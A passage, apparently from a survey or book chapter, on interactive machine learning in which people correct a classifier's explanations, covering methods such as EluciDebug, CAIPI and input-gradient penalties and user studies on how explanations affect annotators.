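| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Judging words helped in every task when the number of labelled documents was the same. But someone who judges ten words after every document needs about five minutes for seven documents, and could have labelled about 21 documents in that time. In four of the five tasks, 22 labels alone gave a higher score than seven labels with word judgments. In the fifth, which was to find news stories about Hurricane Mitch, adding word judgments gave a far higher score, probably because there were so few of these stories that the system rarely found one to learn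 from.

This rough estimate may undervalue word feedback. People could highlight words while reading a document, which would take less time than judging them separately and would help them understand the words. One participant did not recognise "ct" as useful for finding earnings reports until she read some documents and realised that it stood for cents. In the simulation, people also needed to judge words only at the start, since most of the useful words had come up within about ten rounds. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) later introduced DUALIST, an interactive system that learns from labels on both words and documents.

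Choosing words helps less as labels accumulate. Raghavan and colleagues found that a classifier with few labels did best with a few well-chosen words, but one with 1,000 labels did better with all the words. Labels are therefore a serious alternative to reasons when they are plentiful and easy to get. Reasons still have the advantage when the category is rare or when a shortcut always appears together with the right feature.

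### Do people need to see the model's reasons?

Raghavan's participants gave useful reasons without seeing any model's explanation, as had the annotators of film reviews. So the claim that people must know what a model has learned before they can help it is too strong. Teso and colleagues also make the weaker, more defensible claim that uninformed feedback may waste people's effort. Without an explanation, the office worker might spend her time giving feedback on words the filter already uses correctly.

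Some corrections would also never occur to a person who had not seen the model's reasons. If you ask people how to recognise a wolf, they may mention its muzzle or legs, but they are unlikely to add that snow doesn't count unless they know the model relied on it.

The explanation also influences which corrections people make. In Stumpf's study, 69% of the suggestions to change a word's weight came from people looking at keyword explanations, and 63% of the suggestions to combine features came from people looking at similar messages. One participant complained that a similar-message explanation contained only the word "points". The classifier had used all the words in the message, but the explanation showed only the highest-weighted words that both messages shared. A system that acted on this complaint would have tried to fix a fault the classifier did not have.

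People can respond to an explanation only as far as the system lets them. Drawing on distinctions that Sokol and Flach make, one can separate three channels:

| Channel | What the office worker can do | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed explanation | Read that "team" and "meeting" counted toward "work" | Her understanding |
| Explanation she can question | Ask where the message would have gone without "team" | Her understanding and the explanation |
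| Explanation whose correction changes the model | Tell the filter that "team" should not count | The filter itself |

Sokol and Flach are mainly interested in explanations that people can question. For example, LIME might divide a picture of a dog into patches that cut across the ears and tail. They suggest letting the user merge patches until each matches a recognisable part, and then explaining the prediction again. This gives the user a better explanation but doesn't change the classifier. They contrast this with EluciDebug, whose users can change the classifier but cannot question the explanation.

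Feedback through explanations lets users' corrections change the model, and letting users ask questions as well could make those corrections better. Before telling the filter to ignore "team", the worker could check what it would do without the word. Sokol and Flach warn that a malicious user could ask enough questions to extract private data or learn how to game the model. This risk matters more for a bank than for a personal mail filter.

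### A vocabulary that both sides can use

A person can correct a system's reason only if both have a way to refer to it. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the feature "lives in water" is already available. For Stumpf's participants, the features they needed were often unavailable. One wanted the classifier to treat odd punctuation as a sign of personal mail, but it could use only words and addresses.

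In a 2022 position paper, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that AI systems need symbols that people understand, such as words for objects and properties, to explain themselves and take advice. They left open whether a system should also use symbols in its internal reasoning. A neural network could work with numbers that no one can interpret, as long as something translated between those numbers and the person's terms. When a person needs a term that the system lacks, the two must be able to add it.

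Adding a term may require the work that explanations were supposed to save. Dix and colleagues give the example of a doctor who bases a diagnosis on an "irregular heart rhythm" when the system has only the raw heart trace. The doctor can label some traces as irregular, and perhaps mark where the irregularity appears. The system must learn the term from those labels before it can use the doctor's reason. The effort is worthwhile if the same term is useful in many later corrections.

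Ashwin Srinivasan, Michael Bain and Enrico Coiera argued, also in 2022, that designers should aim for "two-way intelligibility" instead of explanations that only the machine gives. In a later formal model, Srinivasan and others describe a person and a machine that take turns to send each other a prediction with an explanation. The one who receives the message compares both parts with their own view:

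- If both the prediction and the explanation agree, they ratify the message.
- If only one of the two agrees, they revise their own view or, if they cannot, refute the message.
- If neither agrees, they reject it.

In this approach, an explanation is intelligible if it leads the recipient to confirm or revise a prediction, whether a doctor is explaining to a machine or a machine to a doctor. The protocol also detects a model that identifies a wolf correctly but only because of the snow around it. The human and the model then agree on the label but not on the explanation, so one of them has to revise or object. However, agreement does not prove correctness, because a doctor and a machine could both come to accept the same bad reason.

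People's reasons are also often narrower than they sound. In another example from Dix and colleagues, an employer picks one job candidate "because they have a PhD and high publication rate", and later picks another for industrial experience and large grants. Each reason is true, but only for cases like the one at hand. A system that turned the first reason into a general rule would reject the second candidate. Asking why this candidate and not that one, as in Dasgupta and colleagues' protocol, makes the limits of the answer clearer.

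### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

People can't put some of their expertise into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and recognising a face is a standard example. People using Crayons could easily paint over a hand in a picture, but few could have stated a rule for identifying skin from its colour values. If the office worker tried to explain such a judgement, she might invent a plausible but wrong reason, which would be worse for the model than a label alone.

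Kambhampati has argued that AI research swung too far toward tacit knowledge, so that systems now learn from examples even what people could have told them. Tax rules and hospital procedures are written down, so making a system rediscover them from thousands of cases would be wasteful. By the same reasoning, explanations are a poor way to teach a task that people perform without knowing how they do it.

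Demonstrations suit many such tasks. A person who wants a robot to pour tea can guide its arm through the movement, which conveys timing and force that are hard to describe. When people can't perform a task well themselves, they can often still say which of two attempts is better. Developers of language models rely on this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices between alternative answers.

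But like labels, demonstrations and preferences don't show which features mattered. A teacher may prefer one answer about photosynthesis because it is shorter or friendlier, or because it uses words her pupils know. Dix and colleagues suggest asking her for her reason as well as her choice. She could then write that the vocabulary suits her middle school students, and a system might apply that to other subjects. They propose this as a direction for research, and note that the main difficulty is getting a system to learn from reasons written in people's own words.

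## How does a corrected explanation change a model?

When the office worker tells her mail filter that the sender's name is a bad reason, a program has to turn her objection into a change in the model's weights. It can edit the weights directly, add training examples in which the name no longer predicts the label, or change the goal of training so that relying on the name counts as an error in itself. Direct editing makes sense only if a person can interpret the weights. Added examples suit any model that can be retrained. A changed training goal suits neural networks and other models whose output varies smoothly with their input.

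### Editing the weights of a mail filter

EluciDebug, the email program that Kulesza and colleagues described in 2015, uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. For a message d and a folder c, it calculates:

Pr(c | d) = Pr(c) × Pr(d | c) / Pr(d)

Pr(c) is the share of training messages in folder c. Pr(d | c) is the product of the probabilities of the message's words in that folder, with each word counted every time it occurs. Pr(d) is the same for every folder, so it doesn't affect which folder is most probable.

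Suppose the work and personal folders are the same size, so the odds that a message is work mail start at 1 to 1. "Bob" is four times as likely in work mail as in personal mail, and "baseball" is twice as likely in personal mail. For a message with both words, the odds of "work" are 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%. If the worker changes the filter, without labelling anything, so that "Bob" counts equally for both folders, the odds become 1 × 1/2, or 1 to 2. The probability of "work" falls to 33%, and the message moves to the personal folder.

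She makes this change through the formula for a word's probability:

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p for all words + sum of F for all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The smoothing term p, normally 1, is an imaginary extra occurrence, so that a word missing from a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. EluciDebug draws two bars for each word, one per folder, and the user changes p by dragging a bar.

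Suppose the filter uses ten words, and each folder contains 100 occurrences of them. "Baseball" occurs three times in personal mail and once in work mail, so its probabilities are 4/110 for personal mail and 2/110 for work mail. If the worker drags the personal bar up until p is 5, the personal probability becomes 8/114, nearly four times the work probability.

As she labelled more mail, the real occurrences would gradually outweigh the imaginary ones. With ten times as many messages, there would be thirty real occurrences and still only five imaginary ones. Kulesza and colleagues therefore made the program recalculate p after each new label to keep it in proportion to F. In this example, p would rise to 50, and the word's probability would stay where she had set it.

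### Designing an explanation that people can correct

Kulesza and colleagues derived EluciDebug's design from seven principles. The first three concern the explanation, and the other four concern the correction.

| Principle | What it requires | How EluciDebug applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Do not describe the model as simpler than it is | Shows both kinds of evidence in the formula, words and folder size |
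| Be complete | Do not leave out important information | Lists every word the filter uses |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep the explanation short enough to take in | Starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | Let people correct the explanation itself | Lets users add words, remove them and drag their bars |
| Be reversible | Let people take back a harmful correction | Has an undo button with no limit |
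| Always honour feedback | Never appear to ignore a correction | Keeps edits in proportion as labels accumulate |
| Show incremental changes | Show what each correction did | Marks rising and falling numbers with arrows, and shades messages whose predicted folder has changed |

An explanation can be sound without being complete. An explanation that describes a neural network as a decision tree is unsound because it describes a different model. One that shows only ten of a model's 10,000 features may be accurate, but it is incomplete. Either shortcut would make the explanation easier to read. Kulesza and colleagues instead shrank the model so that a sound and complete explanation would fit on the screen. In their tests, the classifier was no more accurate with fifty words than with ten.

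Someone who needs a large model can't use that solution. Teso and colleagues judge all the methods in their survey by much the same principles, and find that no general method yet satisfies every one of those principles.

### Thirty minutes with EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues tested the program with 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. The task was to separate messages about hockey from those about baseball. Each folder began with five labelled messages, and another 1,185 had no label. Forty people used EluciDebug, while 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. Both groups had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

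| Average per person | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | None |
| F1 gained per action | 0.0034 | 0.0016 |
| Final F1 of the classifier they worked on | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 after retraining on their labels with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of how the classifier works (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Each correction in EluciDebug improved the classifier about twice as much as a label did in the version that only accepted labels, and EluciDebug's final classifiers were better. But the result reversed when Kulesza and colleagues later retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages. The classifiers from the label-only group then performed much better, because that group had supplied almost four times as many labels.

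The retraining used only labels, not the word edits. The EluciDebug group's 47 labels produced an F1 score of 0.87, slightly above the 0.85 of the classifiers that the same people had edited by hand. So the edits made up for a vocabulary that Kulesza and colleagues had kept small to make the model readable, and a less readable classifier did as well without them. Editing words therefore helps less when labels are easy to get, as Raghavan and colleagues also found.

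The word tools may also have discouraged labelling. Three people in the EluciDebug group labelled no messages, while everyone in the other group labelled at least 56. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that where labels are quick to give, designers should combine both kinds of feedback and stress to users that labels are useful.

The EluciDebug group scored 52% higher on the test of understanding. Most of the difference came from "subtle" words, which influenced the classifier without an obvious link to the topic. However, the researchers gave this group a list of important words, like the one in the program, to use during the test, so the score partly measures whether people could read such a list, not only what they had learned. Both groups did badly on questions about folder size, which EluciDebug had explained with a bar graph. Across all participants, people who understood the classifier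 better tended to train better ones, but the correlation was a modest 0.28.

### Copies that break the shortcut

A neural network has no single weight for "Bob" that the worker could drag. CAIPI, a method from Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, avoids the problem by correcting the training data instead of the weights. It gets its explanations from LIME, which scores the parts of an input, and its name from the caipirinha, a cocktail made with limes. CAIPI adds corrections to the active learning loop. Once the loop has trained a model and selected an example, it continues as follows:

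1. The system shows the person the example, the model's prediction and an explanation.
2. If the prediction is wrong, the person corrects the label. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the features that should not count.
3. For each marked feature, the system makes c copies of the example. It changes that feature in each copy, for instance to a random value, and keeps everything else, including the label.
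4. The algorithm adds the example and its copies to the training data and retrains, and the loop starts again with a new example.

In CAIPI, the worker corrects an explanation only when the filter's answer is right, so for the misfiled baseball message she would just supply the label. She would correct the explanation for a message such as Bob's note about next year's budget, which the filter correctly labels "work", but mainly because Bob sent it. If she marks "Bob" and c is three, CAIPI adds three copies of the note with other senders' names, all labelled "work". The words about the budget appear in all four messages and Bob's name in only one, so retraining shifts weight from his name to those words.

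Teso and Kersting explain the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two copies of an example differ only in the marked feature. If the classifier has to give both exactly the same score, that feature's weight must be zero, because any other weight would make the scores differ. In practice, training only requires both copies to be on the correct side of the boundary, so they push the weight toward zero but don't guarantee that it gets there.

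The main test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The researchers added a small grey square to a corner of every picture. The square's shade depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures, which gave the network a shortcut, but was random in the test pictures.

| Copies added per training picture | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
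|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the first copy, and the fifth added little. Five copies make the training set six times as large, which increases storage and training time. Accuracy on the training pictures fell because the shortcut had helped the model classify them.

Another experiment showed that the effect of corrections depends on the type of model. It used pictures of five by five coloured pixels, and two rules could define the positive class. Either the four corners had the same colour, or the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. Every picture satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could not learn from the labels which rule was meant. Teso and Kersting chose one rule at a time and corrected the explanations to match it. A classifier designed to rely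 on few features moved clearly toward the chosen rule. A standard version that spreads its weight over many features hardly responded, because it could satisfy the corrections and still use both rules.

In these experiments, a program acted as the annotator and marked every wrong feature without mistakes. Seventeen students also took part in the research, but they only judged whether a simulated learner had found the right rule. Real annotators would miss some features, so Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, suggest giving the copies less weight. They also warn that a barely trained model may produce arbitrarily bad explanations, which could draw people's attention to the wrong parts of an example. They recommend hiding explanations for the first few rounds.

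### Penalising a wrong reason

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, changed the goal of training instead of the data. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The usual loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Their version has three parts:

L = E + λ₁R + λ₂W

- E = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ measures wrong answers. For example n and class k, yₙₖ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives it. E is small when the correct classes get high probabilities.
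- R = Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² measures wrong reasons. A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant to example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called an input gradient, measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in that feature.
- W = Σᵢ θᵢ² adds up the squares of the model's weights θᵢ. Many training methods include this term to discourage extreme weights.

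The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third parts count. If nobody has marked anything, R is zero and training proceeds as usual.

To see how the penalty works, suppose a classifier uses two features, an animal's muzzle and the snow around it, to calculate the probability that the animal is a wolf. Each feature is +1 if it points to a wolf and −1 if it points to a husky. The classifier multiplies the features by their weights, adds the results to get a score s, and turns this into a probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). In the training pictures, every wolf stands in snow and no husky does, so the two features always agree. A person then marks snow as irrelevant. For one picture, R is (w × (1 − 2p))², where w is the weight on snow.

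| Weight on muzzle | Weight on snow | "Wolf" for a wolf in snow | Error E | Penalty R | "Wolf" for a wolf without snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.32 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.58 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 0.13 | 0 | 88% |

All four classifiers make identical predictions on the training pictures, so E is the same for all of them. W is smallest for equal weights, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². Only R is smallest for the classifier that ignores snow. If training starts from equal weights, the penalty lowers the weight on snow. This makes the predictions less certain and raises E, so training increases the weight on the muzzle, which is not penalised. If the muzzle were not among the features, the same penalty would reduce the classifier to guessing.

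Choosing λ₁ is awkward because researchers usually pick such settings by testing accuracy on held-back data, which often contain the same shortcut, so the test would favour a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the terms for answers and reasons are about the same size. In their tests, a value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a far larger one reduced the model to guessing.

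They chose to penalise wrong reasons rather than reward right ones because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant feature should be. They chose input gradients partly for speed, because training requires explaining every example repeatedly. On a laptop, LIME took 1.54 seconds to explain one picture of a handwritten digit, while the gradient took 0.000045 seconds.

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection, with added grey squares like those that Teso and Kersting later put on pictures of clothing. The network was 96% accurate on the original test pictures. The misleading squares lowered its test accuracy to 55%, and the penalty restored it to about the original level. Another test combined measurements of iris flowers with unrelated medical data on breast tumours, so that either set predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements from the test data lowered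 accuracy from 92% to 81% without the penalty, but made almost no difference with it. On Teso and Kersting's clothing pictures, training with the penalty gave 85.3% accuracy, about the same as CAIPI with three to five copies.

The number of corrections needed depends on how training uses them. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with the coloured five-by-five pictures, the network always learned the rule about corners unless the researchers intervened. Switching it to the other rule took about 1,000 marked pictures, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included marked pictures.

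They also proposed a method for when nobody has marked any features. An algorithm trains one model, marks the features that model relied on most, and trains the next model with a penalty on those features. After several rounds, an expert compares models that are similarly accurate for different reasons and picks the most sensible. On the digits, the second model already performed as if the squares were not there, although some later ones began to use them again. The expert still has to recognize a good reason, but does not have to write it down beforehand.

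### Diseased leaves on a telltale gel

The digits and clothing had artificial shortcuts. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, found a real one while training networks to detect a fungal disease in sugar beet. They had 2,410 images of small discs cut from leaves, 504 healthy and 1,906 from plants they had infected. These hyperspectral images recorded many narrow bands of light, including some the eye cannot see. Each disc lay on agar, a nutrient gel.

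The network was 99% accurate, which the researchers found suspicious for such a difficult task. They inspected it with Grad-CAM, a type of saliency map. For infected samples, the network relied on the gel around the leaf, even when the leaf had visible spots. The gel under infected leaves reflected light differently from the gel under healthy ones.

A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers then marked everything outside the leaf in every image and retrained the network. They used the loss by Ross and colleagues, but applied its penalty to the Grad-CAM map instead of the input gradients. The retrained network relied on the leaf tissue, and often on the diseased spots.

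The original test images contained the same telltale gel, so they could not show whether this was an improvement. Schramowski and colleagues therefore also tested both networks on images whose background they had replaced with a uniform value. The accuracies below weight healthy and diseased samples equally, so guessing would score 50%.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
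| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, average value of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, average value of the whole image | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

When the gel was no longer a clue, the corrected network did better than the original, which in one version of the test did no better than guessing. Replacing the backgrounds is still an artificial test, because the researchers had no images of leaves photographed without the problem.

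On ordinary colour images, Schramowski and colleagues tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000 but could not make the network ignore the background completely. The corrected hyperspectral network mostly used light outside the range of an ordinary colour camera, so the colour images probably contained too little relevant information for the network to stop relying on the background.

The researchers had already outlined every leaf, so they could have cut the background out of the images before training. They explain that they didn't because scientists often don't know in advance what a network should ignore, and can explore its reasons before deciding. The saliency maps did reveal the problem with the gel. But once the physiologist had ruled out the whole background, the images hardly needed individual attention. The researchers also describe this exchange with the physiologist as simulated. The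 study is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty works on real data than that scientists would want to correct explanations one by one.

### Correcting examples, rules and concepts

In all the methods so far, people correct features such as words or pixels. Teso and colleagues also describe systems in which people correct the other kinds of machine explanation.

| What the person corrects | What the person does | How the model changes | Main difficulty |
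|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | Relabels an example, or says that it should not have so much influence | It retrains on the corrected or rebalanced data | Finding the influential examples takes heavy computation and can go wrong when labels are noisy |
| Rules | Adds, removes or edits a condition | A layer on top adjusts its decisions, or it retrains on examples that follow the new rule | Two people's rules may conflict |
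| Concepts | Says that the model has learned a concept wrongly or should not use it | It relearns the concept or changes its weight in the decision | Somebody has to find concepts that both people and the model can use |

CINCER, a system for correcting examples that Teso helped to develop, checks new labels as they arrive. If the worker files a message under "personal" and the model predicts a different label with high confidence, the system flags the message for her to check. It also shows her the older messages that contributed most to the conflict, because one of those may be the mislabeled one. She can relabel the new message or an older one. Another system, HILDIF, lets people judge whether an example deserves its influence. It then strengthens the relevant examples by adding copies with some words replaced by synonyms.

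People can predict the effect of editing a rule fairly easily. For example, a loan officer could raise a minimum age from 26 to 30 or delete a condition about gender. A method by Elizabeth Daly and colleagues stores such edits in a layer on top of the old model and applies them to new cases. This needs no retraining, but the results get worse as the edits move further from what the model would have done. FROTE, a related method, generates artificial examples that follow the edited rules and retrains the model on them. It can handle rules that differ considerably from the model's existing behaviour.

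Corrections to concepts can separate reasons that share the same pixels, such as an object's shape and its colour. Wolfgang Stammer and colleagues built a system that lets users stop a model from using a certain object's shape, and found that pixel-level corrections could not always fix this kind of error. A correction to a concept also applies to every picture that contains the concept, so people may need to make fewer corrections. In some concept-based models, a person can also overrule a concept for a single case, which corrects that decision without changing the model. For example, a doctor could mark a fracture as absent from a scan and see the diagnosis change.

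Users can directly edit some neural networks too. FIND, a tool for text classifiers, shows the words that most strongly activate each of a network's internal features, and lets users switch off any feature that looks irrelevant. It works like EluciDebug's word list, except that each entry is a cluster of words grouped by the network, and users have to work out what the words have in common.

### Six methods on the same tasks

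The inventors of most of these methods designed their own tests. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) ran six of the methods on the same three tasks, although some of the team had helped develop several of them. Two tasks used the digits and clothing with grey squares. The third used photographs of skin lesions, some of which had coloured patches beside them.

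Four of the methods penalise wrong reasons but calculate the explanation differently. Two of these are the original loss by Ross and colleagues and the Grad-CAM version from the leaf study. Right for Better Reasons uses influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect the model, and CDEP uses an explanation that accounts for how features act together. The fifth method, HINT, rewards the network for responding to regions that a person has marked as relevant. The last method adds corrected copies, as CAIPI does.

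The first three columns of numbers show accuracy on test images. The last column shows the change in accuracy on digits, in percentage points, when the feedback marked an arbitrary area that contained neither the digit nor the square.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions | Effect of meaningless feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | – |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | +3.3 |
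| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% | −4.2 |
| Right for Better Reasons | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% | −22.1 |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% | +17.8 |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | +4.1 |
| Corrected copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | +0.3 |

Without any squares, the same networks reached 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothing, so the best methods removed practically all of the harm. But no method was best on every test. Right for Better Reasons was best on digits but worst on skin lesions. It also needed much more computation, and meaningless feedback ruined its results. Training on corrected copies was unaffected by meaningless feedback, as it should be, but it needed many more corrections than the input-gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen.

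CDEP's last figure is the most troubling in the table because meaningless feedback improved it by 17.8 points and correct feedback by 18.2, so the content of the feedback hardly mattered. A researcher who tested CDEP only with correct feedback would have wrongly credited the improvement to the person's knowledge. Any study that reports a gain from corrected explanations therefore needs a comparison with meaningless feedback.

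Friedrich and colleagues also tried incomplete feedback, with marks covering only half of each square. Most methods did nearly as well on digits as they had with complete marks. Corrected copies gained only 6.7 points instead of 20, because the half of the square left in every copy still revealed the answer. This is a practical weakness, since a hurried person is more likely to mark part of a shortcut than all of it.

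People usually discover a shortcut after a model has finished training, so the researchers also trained networks on the misleading pictures before introducing the corrections. The networks recovered with four of the methods, but not with CDEP or Right for Better Reasons. Retraining from scratch is therefore not always necessary, at least for networks this small.

On the skin lesions, no method improved accuracy, even though the researchers had removed images with patches from the test set. The corrected networks' explanations highlighted the patches less, especially when the researchers measured this with the same type of explanation that the method had penalised. After the correction, the saliency maps also highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, another possible shortcut that nobody had marked. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes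 that many remedies work only on shortcuts that somebody has already identified. Penalising one wrong reason can lead the model to rely on another, and rewarding the right region does not stop it from using a wrong one as well. Friedrich and colleagues recommend combining penalties and rewards.

These figures date from 2022 and describe fairly small image networks. A program supplied the feedback, and in most tests it gave a correction for every training picture, which meant 60,000 corrections for the digits. Friedrich and colleagues left large pre-trained models to future work and expected computing power to be a particular problem for them. Researchers have continued to use the approach on image classifiers, as in the 2026 study of gender classification by Satriani and colleagues.

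## Does seeing a model's reasoning make people better teachers?

Most tests of CAIPI and similar methods used a flawless program as the teacher. Human teachers may overlook a fault in an explanation, get tired, or accept a bad reason because it looks plausible. Researchers who tested human teachers have measured the quality of their feedback, the accuracy of the resulting model and people's trust in it. An explanation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or worse.

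The EluciDebug study can't isolate the effect of seeing a model's reasoning, because the people who saw explanations also had tools for editing words, and the comparison group had neither. To measure that effect alone, researchers have to vary the explanation and keep the ways of giving feedback the same.

### Labelling with and without the model's reasons

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, did this with a model that really learned, retraining after every answer. The model selected profiles from a US census survey, and 36 workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve workers saw only the profile and gave a label. Twelve also saw the model's prediction, which they could accept or reject. The remaining twelve saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most. Everyone labelled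 20 profiles for a barely trained model and 20 for a model that had already learned from 200 correct labels.

The participants practised on 20 profiles beforehand and could look up income statistics at any time. The task was still hard, because uncertainty sampling selects doubtful cases. One of the researchers, who knew the data well, gave the right answer only 75% of the time.

| | Profile only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
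|---|---|---|---|
| **Barely trained model** | | | |
| Correct labels | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Labels that agreed with the model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Model accuracy after 20 labels | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Trust in the model (1–5) | 3.14 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| Mental workload (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.71 | 3.00 |
| **Well-trained model** | | | |
| Correct labels | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Labels that agreed with the model | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
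| Model accuracy after 20 labels | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| Trust in the model (1–5) | 3.00 | 2.71 | 2.99 |
| Mental workload (1–5) | 2.25 | 2.67 | 3.14 |

The explanations did not produce better models. Twenty labels raised the accuracy of the barely trained model by 12 to 14 percentage points and hardly changed that of the well-trained one, with no significant differences between the groups. A study with twelve people in each group could easily miss a benefit of a few points, but the averages show no sign of one.

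However, the model learned only from labels, so the explanations could help it only by leading people to choose better ones. People who saw the bar chart could also rate it and write comments, but Ghai and colleagues collected these to find out what people wanted to say and did not train the model on them. The experiment therefore tests whether seeing a model's reasons improves people's labels, but not whether correcting those reasons improves the model.

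For the well-trained model, people's labels were right only 54% to 59% of the time, little better than guessing. By then, its queries were mainly about profiles that people also found ambiguous. People are unreliable labelers even on ordinary cases, and active learning makes their task harder as the model improves.

### When an explanation persuades the teacher

People who saw explanations agreed with the model more often than the other groups did. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a person's judgement stays too close to a suggestion they have already seen. The effect of explanations on the labels depended on how well people knew the task, which Ghai and colleagues measured by scores in a practice round. People with high scores labelled more accurately when they saw the explanation as well as the prediction than when they saw only the prediction, while people with low scores labelled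 less accurately with the explanation and were more likely to accept wrong predictions.

The researchers had expected explanations to help most where people knew least. A likely reason for the opposite result is that a knowledgeable person can check a chart in which marriage counts heavily toward a high income, and may decide that it counts too heavily. Someone who has no idea how much it should count may just find the prediction more convincing. The office worker knows her own mail well, so she is in a good position to benefit from explanations, but hired annotators who label medical scans after a short briefing may not be.

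This finding suggests that subject experts would make better use of explanations, but it is only indirect evidence. All the participants were online workers with a few minutes' training, and they had no stake in how well the model worked afterwards. Ghai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways to reduce anchoring. People could make their own judgement before seeing the explanation, or the system could show some influential features without revealing its prediction.

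Explanations also take effort to read. The group that saw them had the highest average workload, but the statistical analysis showed an increase over plain labelling only among people who knew something about AI, who may have studied the charts more carefully. Satisfaction fell only among people with a low "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone tends to seek out and enjoy demanding thought. With so few people and so many possible subgroups, some of these differences could be due to chance, as could some of the results for task knowledge.

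### What people said about the reasons

The comments are better evidence that explanations change the content of feedback. People who saw only predictions commented mostly on jobs, saying for instance that craft and repair work probably doesn't pay more than $80,000. But a person's job was not always the feature that influenced the model most. People who saw the bar chart commented on a wider range of features and often pointed out ones that surprised them, such as marital status, race or gender.

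They left 258 comments, of which 142 contained usable feedback. In 81 of these they wanted a feature to have more or less weight, and in 28 they wanted to remove a feature, add one or reverse its effect. Others compared features or described how two should combine, for example that years of education matter little after a certain age. The typical comment on weight mentioned one feature and gave a direction but no number.

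These comments support the argument that people need to know what a model has learned before they can direct their feedback at its faults. But only one person asked for a feature that was missing from the chart. People who rely on an explanation may correct what it contains and forget to ask what the model has left out.

The participants could also rate each explanation. They gave higher ratings when the model's prediction was right, so the ratings carried some information about the model's mistakes. But they seemed less inclined to criticise the reasons for a prediction they accepted than to find the reasons fairly sensible for one they rejected. CAIPI depends on people criticising the reasons for predictions they accept, since it collects corrected explanations only when the answer is right. A person who agrees with the answer may not look hard at the reasons, which is a problem for any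 method meant to catch shortcuts.

### Explanations with and without a way to respond

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied the explanation and the means of feedback separately in a larger pair of experiments, reported in *No Explainability without Accountability*. They asked 360 Mechanical Turk workers, 180 in each experiment, to imagine sorting their boss's email into messages about hockey and messages about baseball. Each person reviewed 20 of the model's predictions. Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted in every message. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named three words the model should use and the sport they indicated.

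The model was a word-counting classifier like EluciDebug's. In the first experiment it had learned from 16 messages and was right 76.5% of the time. In the second it had learned from 200 and was right 94.4% of the time. Neither version changed while people used it. The researchers told those who gave feedback that the model would learn from it afterwards, and later retrained the model themselves to measure how much the feedback helped.

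| Average accuracy | Before feedback | After learning from labels | After learning from words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 76.5% | 83.6% | 86.2% |
| Strong model | 94.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

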